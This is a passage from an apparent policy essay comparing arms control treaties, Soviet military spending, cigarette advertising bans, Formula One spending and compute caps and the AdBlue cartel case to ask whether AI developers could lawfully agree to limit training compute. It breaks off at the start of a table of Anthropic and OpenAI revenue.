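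Adding warheads cost less than adding the interceptors to stop them. Suppose a defender needs one interceptor for each incoming warhead. If the attacker replaces the single warhead on each missile with three, the defender must buy three times as many interceptors, but the attacker needs no new silos. American engineers had started work on missiles with several independently aimed warheads partly because of missile defenses. Missile defense is a nearly ideal case for the cost argument because neither side gains anything lasting by building a defense that the other can cancel for less than it cost.

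The argument persuaded neither government at first. In 1967 McNamara tried and failed to convince the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that both countries should limit defenses to prevent an arms race. President Lyndon Johnson then overruled McNamara, partly because he feared that opponents would accuse him in the 1968 election of allowing an "ABM gap". McNamara announced a small system called Sentinel to stop the few missiles that China might eventually have. Ten of its fifteen sites were in major urban areas, and critics called them "megaton magnets" because the Soviet Union would aim at them.

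President Richard Nixon's administration halted Sentinel in February 1969. In March, Nixon proposed Safeguard, which used similar technology at up to twelve sites. The first two would protect American missile silos in Montana and North Dakota. Schwartz (1997), in *Missile Defense*, puts the expected cost at $10.3 billion including operation, or $43.2 billion in 1996 dollars.

### A tied vote in the Senate

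Congress had pressed earlier administrations to deploy an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, but in March 1969 one of Nixon's advisers expected the Senate to reject even the modified plan by 58 votes to 42. Congressional committees that had relied on the Defense Department's experts now also heard from outside scientists. All the former presidential science advisers opposed the system, as did several people who had run the Pentagon's missile defense research.

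Safeguard's supporters disagreed about its purpose. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, told Nixon that some wanted to protect missile silos and thought defending cities would start a costly arms race. Others hoped Safeguard would be a first step toward defending cities. On August 6, 1969, the Senate split 50 to 50 on a motion that could have stopped the program, and Vice President Spiro Agnew saved the program with his tie-breaking vote. Spinardi finds it harder to explain why the government approved Safeguard than why it later closed the system.

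The vote left Nixon able to bargain with Safeguard, a missile defense system that half the Senate did not want. According to the US Army's *SMDC History*, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kenneth Rush later called Safeguard a "catalyst" for the arms agreements. Rush had an interest in justifying an expensive program, but the sequence of events is consistent with his claim. The Soviet Union rejected limits on missile defenses in 1967, before the United States had decided to build any, and accepted them once construction was under way.

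### What each side gave up in 1972

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on May 26, 1972. It allowed each country to defend two areas, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one. The Soviet Union kept its defense of Moscow, and the United States kept the missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota. The Americans therefore abandoned eleven of their twelve possible sites, and the Soviet government gave up the option of defending the rest of its country. The Senate approved the treaty 88 to 2. The two senators who voted against it thought it immoral to give up a means of protecting the population.

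The United States spent nearly $6 billion on Safeguard, so it avoided at most about $4.3 billion of the projected cost. Congress was responsible for part of that saving. The North Dakota site became fully operational on October 1, 1975, and the House of Representatives voted to close it the next day. Its appropriations committee reasoned that a single site could do little against new Soviet missiles with several warheads each. The treaty permitted the site, and Congress asked for no Soviet concession in return. But the treaty had ruled out the other sites, which made this one less useful and therefore easier to close.

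The treaty restricted deployment much more than research. Schwartz counts $51 billion of American spending on missile defense, in 1996 dollars, after President Ronald Reagan began the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in 1983. The United States spent this money while the treaty was in force, and it was more than twice the $21.5 billion that Safeguard cost in the same dollars.

### From launchers to warheads

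On the same day, Nixon and Brezhnev signed an interim agreement on offensive missiles. People often call it SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which Dario Amodei has used as a model for limits on AI. The agreement covered launchers, the silos and submarine tubes that each hold one missile. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, neither country could build new silos or significantly enlarge old ones, and the agreement capped the number of submarine tubes. It did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile.

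The United States gave up little by agreeing to freeze launchers, because it had stopped adding missiles in 1967, when it had 1,054 on land and 656 in submarines. The Soviet Union was adding about 200 land-based missiles a year. *SALT 1*, by the Federation of American Scientists, puts the Soviet total at around 1,000 when the talks began and around 1,500 when they ended. The Soviet Union agreed to stop adding launchers, and in return the United States accepted having fewer.

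The United States could accept limits on missile launchers because it was ahead in warheads. *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia article, explains that the talks began a year late and that during the delay the United States successfully tested missiles with multiple warheads, five years before the Soviet Union did. The negotiators then left these missiles unrestricted, so a country with 1,710 launchers could put three warheads on every missile and have 5,130 warheads within the agreement.

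The Soviet Union later did the same thing on a larger scale. According to a paper in the CIA's *Rubles* (1985), a file on Soviet military spending, the Soviet land-based force had almost 1,400 launchers in the mid-1980s, slightly fewer than in 1972. But new missiles had given it nearly five times as many warheads. That increase is probably measured from the early 1970s, because the number of launchers alone had grown more than fivefold since 1965. If each missile carried one warhead before the change, the force grew from roughly 1,500 warheads to a little under 7,000.

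| Soviet land-based long-range missiles | Early 1970s | Mid-1980s |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers | about 1,500 | almost 1,400 |
| Warheads (rough calculation) | about 1,500 | just under 7,000 |

Much of the money went into replacing missiles. Between 1976 and 1983 the Soviet Union bought 1,100 land-based long-range missiles and more than 700 for submarines, although it could not add silos. Its total spending on new weapons grew more slowly after the mid-1970s, at less than 1 percent a year, but the CIA attributed this to technical problems, industrial bottlenecks and a decision to modernize factories, and did not mention SALT. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows* reports another explanation from Robert Gates, the agency's deputy director, who thought Soviet leaders might have considered the foreign threat manageable and their existing purchases sufficient. The 1972 agreements may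 have encouraged that belief, but the evidence doesn't show how much money the agreements saved.

The American lead in multiple warheads was temporary. Soviet missiles were larger and could carry heavier loads, so once the Soviet Union had the technology, its missiles were a greater danger to the silos that Safeguard was meant to protect. With a limit on warheads in 1972, the United States would have given up a five-year advantage but might have avoided this danger.

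### What satellites could count

Neither country allowed the other's inspectors in to check the 1972 agreements. Each relied on "national technical means", chiefly satellite photographs, and they set up a joint commission to deal with questions about compliance (Atomic Archive, *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*). Satellites could photograph silos and ABM radars because both are large and stay in one place. Silos also take a long time to dig, and submarines spend years in a shipyard before they go to sea, so satellites could detect new ones during construction.

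Warheads are much harder to count than launchers because they sit under a cover at the tip of the missile. This helps explain why the negotiators limited launchers, though the Americans also wanted to keep their lead in warheads. The number of launchers was a good measure of a missile force while each missile carried a single warhead. Once missiles carried several, both countries could verify the limit and still multiply their destructive power. A limit on AI chips might have a similar weakness if AI progress itself is hard to measure.

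### How heavy was the Soviet burden?

By the 1980s the Soviet Union was devoting a much larger share of its output to the military than the United States, but nobody knew exactly how much. The Soviet government published a single figure for defense spending, which the CIA considered false. The agency therefore estimated the number of Soviet troops and weapons and priced them item by item.

At constant 1970 prices, defense had taken a steady 13 to 14 percent of output since 1965. At current prices, however, its share rose to between 14 and 16 percent by the early 1980s, because costs had apparently risen faster in the defense sector than elsewhere. The agency warned that it trusted its estimates of long-term trends more than those for particular years.

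Other estimates varied more widely. A volume from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated a lower range from budget and labor statistics, according to a 1988 newspaper article, *Report speculates on Soviet military spending*. *The Embattled Soviet Economy*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, collected conflicting figures from 1989, when Soviet officials were still contradicting one another in public. *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2000) drew on later research.

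| Who made the estimate | Military share of Soviet output |
|---|---|
| Dmitri Yazov, Soviet defense minister, 1989 | 3% |
| Mikhail Gorbachev, in public, 1989 | 9% |
| SIPRI volume | 10–15% |
| CIA, constant prices, 1985 | 13–14% |
| CIA, current prices, 1985 | 14–16% |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency, 1989 | 15–17% |
| Brooks and Wohlforth, for the early 1980s | 15–20% |
| Committee on the Present Danger, 1989 | 23–25% |

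The United States spent about 7 percent of its output on defense in the mid-1980s, so Brooks and Wohlforth's range for the Soviet Union implies a burden two to three times as large. Their description of it as at least four times the American level looks too high. The Soviet burden was still severe, and it fell heavily on industries the civilian economy needed. More than a quarter of Soviet machinery production went to the military.

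Soviet military spending had stayed near 14 percent of the economy for twenty years, so that burden can't by itself explain a change of policy in 1987. But the economy's growth rate had fallen by half between 1975 and 1980. In 1985 the CIA thought planned new weapons could raise military costs by up to 4 percent a year while the economy grew by perhaps 2 percent. At those rates, military spending would rise from 14 to 17 percent of the economy in ten years.

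Economic strain on the Soviet Union lasted about twelve years before it led to a missile treaty. The Soviet economy worsened sharply in the mid-1970s. By 1980, members of the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, were discussing their country's relative decline, and in 1982 Brezhnev lectured his commanders about controlling costs. Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, began by planning an increase in military spending for 1986 to 1990. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles came in December 1987.

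### The road to the 1987 treaty

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a new missile that could reach targets throughout Western Europe. Reagan proposed in 1981 that neither country have any missiles of this type, an idea known as the zero option. In late 1983 the United States deployed Pershing II missiles in Europe, and the Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks.

Soviet planners had doubts about fighting a nuclear war in Europe. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* describes General Staff studies from 1968 and 1972. The studies found that armies on a nuclear battlefield could not advance even 50 kilometers a day, though official doctrine called for 150, and that most of the soldiers would die of radiation poisoning. A former party official said that a few party secretaries and the defense minister chose to deploy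 the SS-20 without expert advice, under pressure from missile factories.

The Pershing II frightened Soviet leaders, and Gorbachev compared it to a gun held to the head. Much of the Soviet military supported a deal to remove both countries' missiles because the Soviet Union would give up weapons of doubtful use and be freed from a serious threat.

At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev accepted the zero option for Europe, but only as part of a package that included limits on SDI, and Reagan rejected those limits. In February 1987 Gorbachev separated the intermediate-range missiles from the package. His adviser Alexander Yakovlev had urged this in a memorandum the day before the Politburo agreed to it. According to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), Yakovlev argued that Reagan was politically weak and had less than two years left in office, and that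 the Soviet Union was about to damage its image in Europe by resuming nuclear tests. The economy does not appear among his main arguments. Gorbachev had also become less afraid of SDI, partly because the Soviet scientists Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev doubted that it would work.

In April 1987 Gorbachev angered his officers by agreeing to give up the Oka, a modern mobile missile with a tested range of 400 kilometers, although the treaty would cover only ranges of 500 kilometers or more. He and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, kept Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, out of the meeting until they had settled the matter. The defense minister called the decision a "state crime". A month later a West German amateur pilot landed a small plane in central Moscow, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace the defense minister.

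Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington in December 1987. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles, including 239 Okas, and the United States destroyed 846. The immediate savings were probably small, since both governments had already paid for the missiles and the Oka was expensive to destroy.

Satellites alone could not have verified compliance with this treaty well, because many of the missiles traveled on vehicles that could hide them. The two governments therefore agreed to intrusive inspections on the ground. American officials had expected Soviet resistance, but Gorbachev offered more extensive inspections than they were ready to accept. The complete ban also made checking easier, because any missile left after the deadline was a violation. Under a ceiling, inspectors who found a missile would have had to work out whether it exceeded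 the limit.

### Economic decline or new ideas

Brooks and Wohlforth argue that economic decline forced the Soviet Union to retreat from its rivalry with the West. They stress technology as well as military spending. Western companies were sharing research and spreading production across borders, and the Soviet Union was largely shut out. In 1987 it made 51,000 personal computers, while the United States made nearly 8.7 million. Gorbachev told the Politburo in October 1986 that in another round of the arms race "we will lose it, because we are already at the limit of our capabilities." He feared both the expense of a race and losing it, as the Japanese admirals had in 1921.

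Some of the evidence that economic strain drove Soviet concessions comes from officials who disliked Gorbachev's ideas. Yazov, who became defense minister in 1987 and later joined a coup against Gorbachev, said afterwards that the country lacked the power to keep opposing the West and had to find an alternative to the arms race. Akhromeyev told the American secretary of state that his country was in trouble, which was why it had made "such a lopsided deal on INF". If new ideas had been the main cause, people who rejected them should have drawn different conclusions from the same economic facts.

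In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista emphasizes networks of scientists and physicians from both sides of the Cold War, who spread proposals for reducing the nuclear danger. Von Hippel took part in these exchanges and describes them in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*. He and a colleague answered a letter from Soviet scientists by urging both countries to strengthen the ABM Treaty, and a series of visits followed. Velikhov belonged to this network, and his doubts about SDI helped Gorbachev separate the INF Treaty from it. Gorbachev made his first move against the nuclear arms race on August 6, 1985 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025), when he stopped Soviet nuclear tests without waiting for the United States, a step unlikely to save much money.

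English (2002), in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, objects that Brooks and Wohlforth give too little weight to Gorbachev's reformers. Suri (2024), in *Explaining the End of the Cold War*, combines the two approaches, arguing that a crisis in the early 1980s made change unavoidable and that older ideas and institutions shaped the response.

Economic decline alone does not easily explain the timing of the INF Treaty. Brezhnev and his two successors knew about the decline and capped military spending, but they did not reach a missile treaty. Brooks and Wohlforth themselves date Gorbachev's more radical policies to 1988, when it became clear that his economic program had failed. The Soviet budget deficit rose from 2.4 percent of output in 1986 to 8.8 percent in 1988. But Gorbachev had already separated the INF negotiations from SDI in February 1987 and given up the Oka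 missile that April.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Brooks and Wohlforth do not claim to explain every bargaining position, and they acknowledge that many officers opposed giving up the Oka. According to them, Evangelista doubts that the military supported the first reforms but agrees that shortages later weakened the military's opposition. Economic decline best explains why the Soviet Union needed a less expensive foreign policy and why opponents could not offer a convincing alternative. Ideas and personal contacts better explain why Gorbachev chose these missiles and accepted these terms in 1987.

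Neither account of Soviet decline explains why the United States signed. It was under much less financial pressure than the Soviet Union and gave up fewer than half as many missiles. Reagan also objected to nuclear weapons on moral grounds and wanted to abolish them, as *Nuclear Abolitionism, Strategic Defense Initiative, and the 1987 INF Treaty* describes.

### Weapons given up and weapons kept

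In December 1988 Gorbachev announced the largest Soviet cut of the period, a reduction of half a million troops that needed no treaty and would go ahead whether or not the West did the same. A government that is short of money can often save more by cutting its own forces than by negotiating, but it needs a mutual limit when cutting alone would be dangerous.

The governments were much less willing to bargain away weapons they trusted. In 1972 both kept their submarines and bombers, and the United States kept its multiple warheads. At Reykjavik, Reagan refused to trade SDI for deep cuts in Soviet missiles because he believed in the program, despite its cost and many scientists' doubts. In 2002 President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty to build a new missile defense, which Atomic Archive describes as a $64 billion program.

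Cost helped to remove Safeguard and the SS-20 after experts had questioned their military value, but it seldom persuaded leaders to give up a weapon that they themselves considered decisive. The Oka is the best counterexample, since Soviet officers thought it was one of their finest weapons. However, Gorbachev and Shevardnadze made the decision to give it up, and they valued an agreement more than the missile.

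## Companies that agreed to spend or develop less

AI developers are companies, so agreements between business rivals may be a better guide to their behavior than arms treaties. American cigarette makers offered in 1969 to stop advertising on television and radio, and Congress turned the offer into a law. In 2009 three German carmakers agreed to fit small tanks for an exhaust-cleaning fluid, and the European Commission later imposed fines of €875 million for the agreement. Since 2021, motor racing's governing body has enforced a spending cap on Formula One teams, which also face limits on the computing they may use to design their cars.

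### Cigarette advertising on television

In the 1960s six companies made nearly all the cigarettes sold in the United States, and they competed mainly by advertising. According to a 1979 article in the Cato Institute's archive, they seldom competed on price because they earned only about one and a half cents a pack, so a one-cent price cut would have cost them two-thirds of their profit. The article adds that their advertising was not primarily meant to create new demand. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) supports this. It found that advertising stimulated competition before the ban but had no significant effect on total demand before or after it, which suggests the companies were competing for a close to fixed number of sales.

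In July 1969 Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, told a Senate subcommittee that the industry would take its commercials off the air by September 1970. The companies wanted an antitrust exemption in return, because an agreement among rivals not to advertise could be an illegal conspiracy. Congress did not grant the exemption and instead banned the commercials from January 2, 1971. The ban probably suited the companies better than their own plan, because it applied to every seller, including newcomers, and the government would punish violators.

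The cigarette companies also had a motive to get antismoking messages off the air. Since 1967 the Federal Communications Commission had required stations that ran cigarette commercials to give free time to these messages, and most of them disappeared along with the commercials. The economist James Hamilton estimated in 1972 that the messages had reduced smoking by much more than the commercials had increased it.

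The companies' savings did not last. According to the Federal Trade Commission, they spent about $361 million on advertising and promotion in 1970, of which about $217 million went to television and radio. In 1971, without those outlets, they spent about $252 million. Total spending had fallen by only $109 million, so about half of the broadcast budget had already moved to newspapers, magazines, billboards and other promotion. By 1975 the total was about $491 million, roughly the 1970 level after adjusting for inflation. By 1980 it was $1.24 billion, some 60 percent above the 1970 level in real terms.

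The cigarette companies may have gained more from weaker competition than from lower spending. *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban* (Eckard, 1991) compared several indicators of competition before and after the ban and concluded that the ban had reduced competition. It also found that profits rose. Mark Mitchell and Harold Mulherin reached a similar conclusion in 1988 with an event study, which compares a company's share returns around a piece of news with what the wider market would predict. But later event studies by Johnson and colleagues (1991) and Lamdin (1999) found no such benefit in tobacco share returns. Investors learned about the ban gradually between early 1969 and the spring of 1970, so an event study's results may depend on which dates the researcher chooses.

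Established brands had another advantage after 1971, because newcomers could no longer reach smokers through television. Tremblay and Tremblay (1999), in *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking*, argue that the ban weakened competition, which raised prices and so reduced smoking. If they are right, the industry could benefit from the ban even after its advertising budget had recovered. A compute cap could likewise help established AI developers without permanently lowering their costs.

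### Formula One's limits on money and computing

Formula One teams design their own cars, and much of the work concerns airflow. Engineers test scale models in wind tunnels and simulate the air around a car on large computers, a method called computational fluid dynamics (CFD). Both methods are expensive, and each season has only one champion no matter how fast the cars are.

Formula One teams failed to maintain a limit they set themselves. In 2009 the sport's governing body, the FIA, proposed capping each team's spending at £40 million a year, but dropped the plan after most teams threatened to start a rival championship. The teams signed an agreement among themselves to restrict staff and testing. They soon accused one another of breaking it, and Ferrari and Red Bull left the teams' association at the end of 2011.

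By 2019 the largest Formula One teams were reportedly spending more than $400 million a year. That October the FIA adopted a cap of $175 million, to begin in 2021. The pandemic then stopped racing for months and cut everyone's revenue, and in May 2020 the teams accepted a cap of $145 million. The cap fell to $140 million in 2022 and $135 million in 2023, with adjustments for inflation and additional races. The cap for 2026 is $215 million, partly because it now includes costs it previously excluded. The original rules exempted drivers' pay, marketing, engines and the salaries of each team's three highest-paid employees. Engine makers have had their own cap since 2023.

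Separate rules restrict aerodynamic testing. The FIA divides the year into six periods and limits each team's wind-tunnel time and computing in each. From 2022 the champion received 70 percent of a standard amount, and each lower place added five percentage points, up to 115 percent for the team in tenth.

| Championship position | Share of standard allowance | Wind-tunnel runs | Hours with the wind on | New car shapes simulated | Computing (million allocation-unit hours) |
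|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 70% | 224 | 56 | 1,400 | 4.2 |
| 7th | 100% | 320 | 80 | 2,000 | 6.0 |
| 10th | 115% | 368 | 92 | 2,300 | 6.9 |

The tenth-placed team could therefore use 64 percent more computing than the champion. The FIA calculates computing use by multiplying the number of processor cores by their running time and clock speed. An earlier version of the rule counted the floating-point operations that a team's chips could theoretically perform. Teams responded by choosing processors that scored low on that count but ran airflow simulations quickly. A cap on AI training measured in FLOP would create a similar incentive to get more out of each counted operation.

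Each team submits audited accounts after the season, and FIA accountants check them. In October 2022 the FIA announced that Red Bull had exceeded the 2021 cap by £1.86 million, or 1.6 percent, in the season its driver Max Verstappen won the title. The team had wrongly left out or adjusted several costs, including catering and sick pay. The FIA accepted that the excess would have been 0.37 percent if Red Bull had treated a tax credit correctly. Red Bull paid a fine of $7 million, about three times the overspend, and lost a tenth of its aerodynamic testing allowance for a year.

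This penalty probably would not deter a team that expected to win a title by cheating. Verstappen kept the 2021 championship, and Red Bull won 21 of the 22 races in 2023 with its reduced testing allowance. But a season's lead is not permanent, because every team starts the next season with no points and the champion has the smallest testing allowance. McLaren won the team title in 2024.

Formula One teams meet most of the conditions for a limit that saves money. Points and prize money depend on finishing order, so the teams lose little if all the cars are somewhat slower. The FIA can inspect accounts and computing records, and it can exclude a team from the championship. A new team needs permission to enter and must follow the same rules, so an outsider cannot take the prize while the existing teams hold back. The FIA also recalculates the teams' testing allowances from public results, so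 the teams do not have to bargain over a fixed ratio, as the navies did over battleships in 1922.

The larger teams also had reasons to accept a rule that favored their weaker rivals. Some belonged to carmakers that wanted to spend less, and all of them needed solvent opponents to race against. A leading AI developer doesn't need solvent rivals, since it can still sell its models after a rival goes bankrupt.

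Mercedes's accounts suggest that the cap raised its team's profit by stopping it from spending additional revenue on a faster car, as it might have done without a cap. The team's after-tax profit rose from about £13 million in 2020 to about £90 million in 2022. Revenue rose by even more, so the increase in profit did not come from cutting total costs. The team could still spend some of the money on exempt activities, and the FIA has had to keep closing gaps in the cap. In 2023, for example, it tightened the rules on ideas that a team acquired from its sister companies' other projects.

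### The carmakers' small tanks

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe. Injecting a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust can remove much of this pollution. A car with a larger AdBlue tank can use more of the fluid or go further between refills. But larger tanks cost more, and if one carmaker fitted them, its rivals might have to do the same.

Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group agreed not to compete in this way. According to the European Commission's (2021) summary of the case, they agreed on June 25, 2009, to use small tanks that would last 10,000 kilometers. The campaign group Transport & Environment, repeating claims in the magazine Der Spiegel, says the agreed size was 8 liters, less than half of what the cars needed. The companies reportedly wanted to avoid "an arms race of tank sizes".

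The Commission objected to the effect on competition and did not decide whether the cars broke emission standards. According to EUbusiness' *EU fines Daimler, VW EUR 875m for colluding on emissions cleaning* (2021), the companies had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, but avoided competing to do so for over five years. The Commission treated this as a restriction "by object", meaning the agreement was illegal by its nature. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory?* explains that the companies therefore could not defend themselves by claiming they had never carried out the agreement.

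The case was the first in which the Commission fined companies for a cartel concerned only with technical development. The Commission reduced the fines by 20 percent because of this novelty, but BMW complained that the reduction was too small. Volkswagen paid €502 million and BMW about €372 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel.

Daimler's immunity illustrates that, besides cheating, a member of an illegal cartel can gain by reporting it, because the authorities may then fine only the other members. An antitrust exemption for AI developers would remove this reason to report, though each developer could still gain by secretly training a larger model.

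The European Commission's competition department also told the carmakers which joint work it had no reason to investigate further. Its letter, *Case AT.40178* (2021), lists a shared software platform for dosing AdBlue, a standard filler neck and common quality standards for the fluid. The companies could also set minimum requirements for parts, since each remained free to demand more. They could share data on expected AdBlue demand if it was anonymous and aggregated.

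Most of these activities left each carmaker free to build a better system than its rivals, but the agreement on tank sizes limited that freedom. By the same reasoning, AI developers could probably agree on a minimum set of safety tests more easily than on a maximum amount of training compute.

### When an agreement to develop less is illegal

Article 101 of the EU's founding treaties prohibits anticompetitive agreements, including those that limit production, technical development or investment. A compute cap could limit all three. An agreement can still be legal if it contributes to technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains no unnecessary restrictions and leaves enough competition in the market. AI developers might argue that avoiding a catastrophe benefits consumers, but they would have to prove that their agreement meets all four conditions.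 The carmakers' case offers little guidance on such a defense because the companies settled.

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts usually apply the rule of reason, under which they weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But some agreements, such as price fixing and bare agreements between competitors to restrict output, are illegal "per se", so courts do not consider the companies' reasons.

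Safety is a weak defense even under the rule of reason. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) discusses the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering work. The Court replied that Congress had already decided in favor of competition, and that companies could not defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself was harmful. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward AI because a catastrophe would harm many people who had never bought the product, but he does not expect a company's lawyers to rely on this.

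Sports leagues have more freedom because they cannot stage a championship without common rules. For this reason, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), although it still struck them down. Formula One's testing limits resemble the rules of a league. AI developers would find that argument harder to use because they can sell competing products without any agreement.

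Developers who defended a compute cap in court by saying that it saved them money would be describing what a cartel does. The carmakers also saved money, and their customers got smaller tanks and dirtier exhaust than competition might have produced. Developers would have a better chance if they showed that the limit was necessary for safety, but even that defense might fail.

Informal government encouragement may not protect companies from antitrust suits when they agree to limit development. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired to eliminate competition in developing pollution controls (*United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*). Time reported that the federal government had encouraged carmakers to work together on these devices, and that the department accused them of delaying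 the technology since 1953.

The parties settled after eight months of negotiation. According to ELR's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981), the settlement barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to safety and emissions regulators. In 1976 a federal appeals court dismissed related suits by 22 states and other plaintiffs, as ELR's *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976) records. No court decided in the government's case whether the companies had broken the law, so the case is more useful as a warning about encouraging cooperation without legal protection than as a precedent.

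A law that imposes the limit offers much stronger protection against antitrust claims. Felstead argues that if a statute required developers to stop at certain capability thresholds, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because companies that obey a legal mandate are not conspiring. However, the statute would have to impose the limit itself. EU law set only a minimum standard for the carmakers' emissions, so it did not protect their private agreement to avoid doing better. Similarly, a government that required only safety tests would not authorize developers to agree on a compute cap.

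An antitrust exemption, by contrast, would permit companies to make an agreement but not require it. It would remove the legal risk, but they would still have to detect cheating and deal with companies outside the agreement. The cigarette makers asked for permission in 1969, and the ban they received instead also solved those two problems.

### Safety agreements among AI companies

Lawyers are now applying antitrust rules to pacing, which means slowing the growth of frontier capabilities without stopping development. The law firm Holland & Knight lists limits on training compute as one possible form of a pacing agreement. It warns that a court could treat companies' promise to slow development together as a restriction on output. A court would look more favorably on companies that jointly invested in safety research while each set its own development schedule. The National Cooperative Research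 and Production Act, a US law that reduces the antitrust risk of joint research, would give only partial protection.

The commitments, verification and penalties for cheating that can make an agreement effective would also, Felstead points out, help a plaintiff prove that the agreement existed. Felstead considers a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and the others then pause work on similar models. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, and much higher if the companies make a formal agreement. An intermediate version, in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, is easier to defend than a formal agreement, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's product.

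Some specialists are more optimistic. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output and promotes competition. He relies on the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which allows restrictions that support a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the AI companies hurt their case by emphasizing the slowdown, when they could have presented common safety protocols as the aim and slower releases as a consequence.

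Lawrence's argument is strongest for an agreement that would prevent a disaster. It is weaker for a general compute cap, because developers would need evidence that training above a particular amount of compute was dangerous and that a less restrictive measure would not work.

On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of their competing products. The plaintiffs claim that a slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They want an injunction and treble damages, which are three times the loss they can prove.

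The plaintiffs have no internal documents and rely on public statements. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint cites discussion of antitrust waivers as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was legally risky. Dario Amodei's request for government help with coordination is therefore part of the case against his company. The plaintiffs still have to show that the executives' statements amounted to an agreement, because each company may lawfully choose to slow down on its own.

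US officials have shown little interest in an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". He meant that established companies could use it to keep out competitors. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because it is already legal. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern.

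Outside government, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many of them wanted official guidance. One said industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. The Chamber published a selection of anonymous answers without counting them, so they are only a rough guide to expert opinion.

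Companies have less guidance on cooperating with competitors than they used to. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* explains that US agencies withdrew their general guidelines on the subject in December 2024 and began a public inquiry into new ones in February 2026. By the autumn the Justice Department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety, and Woodward had mentioned a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity as a possible model. That statement told companies that they could generally share technical information about threats without antitrust trouble. It did not cover agreements about how fast to develop a product, so a similar statement for AI would help companies exchange warnings about dangerous models but might not help them agree to a compute cap.

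Guidance also does not bind private plaintiffs or the states. Courts may find it persuasive, but a developer that followed it could still face years of litigation and treble damages. Only Congress can give full protection, and in June 2026 Felstead saw no sign that it was about to require a pause.

AI developers can lawfully campaign together for a law limiting training compute. The U.S. Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since a 1961 case in which railroads had campaigned for laws against truckers, and the European Commission, in its letter, allowed the carmakers to prepare a common position on future legislation. Both protections cover attempts to influence the government, and neither would excuse a private agreement to limit compute before a law took effect.

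## What the AI race costs and who pays for it

Gerut (2026) reports in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that capital expenditure on technology infrastructure was about $404 billion in 2025. An analyst at S&P Global expected it to reach $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. Whether this spending gives a company a reason to accept limits on training compute may depend on how the company pays for it. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI rent computing power and have relied on investors to cover their losses. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon can pay for much of it with income from older businesses such as advertising and software. Chipmakers earn revenue from the same spending.

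### Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts

Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, on October 26, 2026. It added its results for July to September a week later. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, takes OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 from the journalist Ed Zitron, whose reporting the Financial Times verified. OpenAI's 2026 figures come from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), which draws on press reports of what OpenAI told its investors. Anthropic's 2025 figures in the table are from Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026).

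| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $13.1 billion |
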